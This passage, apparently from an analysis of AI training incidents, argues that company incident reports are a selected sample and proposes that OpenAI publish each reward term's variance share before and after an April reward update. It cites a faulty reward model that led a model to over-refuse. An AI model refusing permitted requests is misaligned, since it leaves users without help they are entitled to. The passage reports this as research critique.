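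Incident reports are also a selected sample, because companies tend to explain faults that users have already noticed and have nothing to explain when a similar reward change does no harm. Two accounts from one company therefore cannot show how often a new reward term causes trouble. The account of OpenAI's faulty reward model, which led to over-refusals, is more useful in one respect, because Mu and colleagues published average rewards for good answers and refusals.

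OpenAI could support its claim about the weakened primary signal in the same way, without revealing any weights. It could publish each term's share of the reward's variance on one fixed set of outputs, both before and after the April update to the reward.
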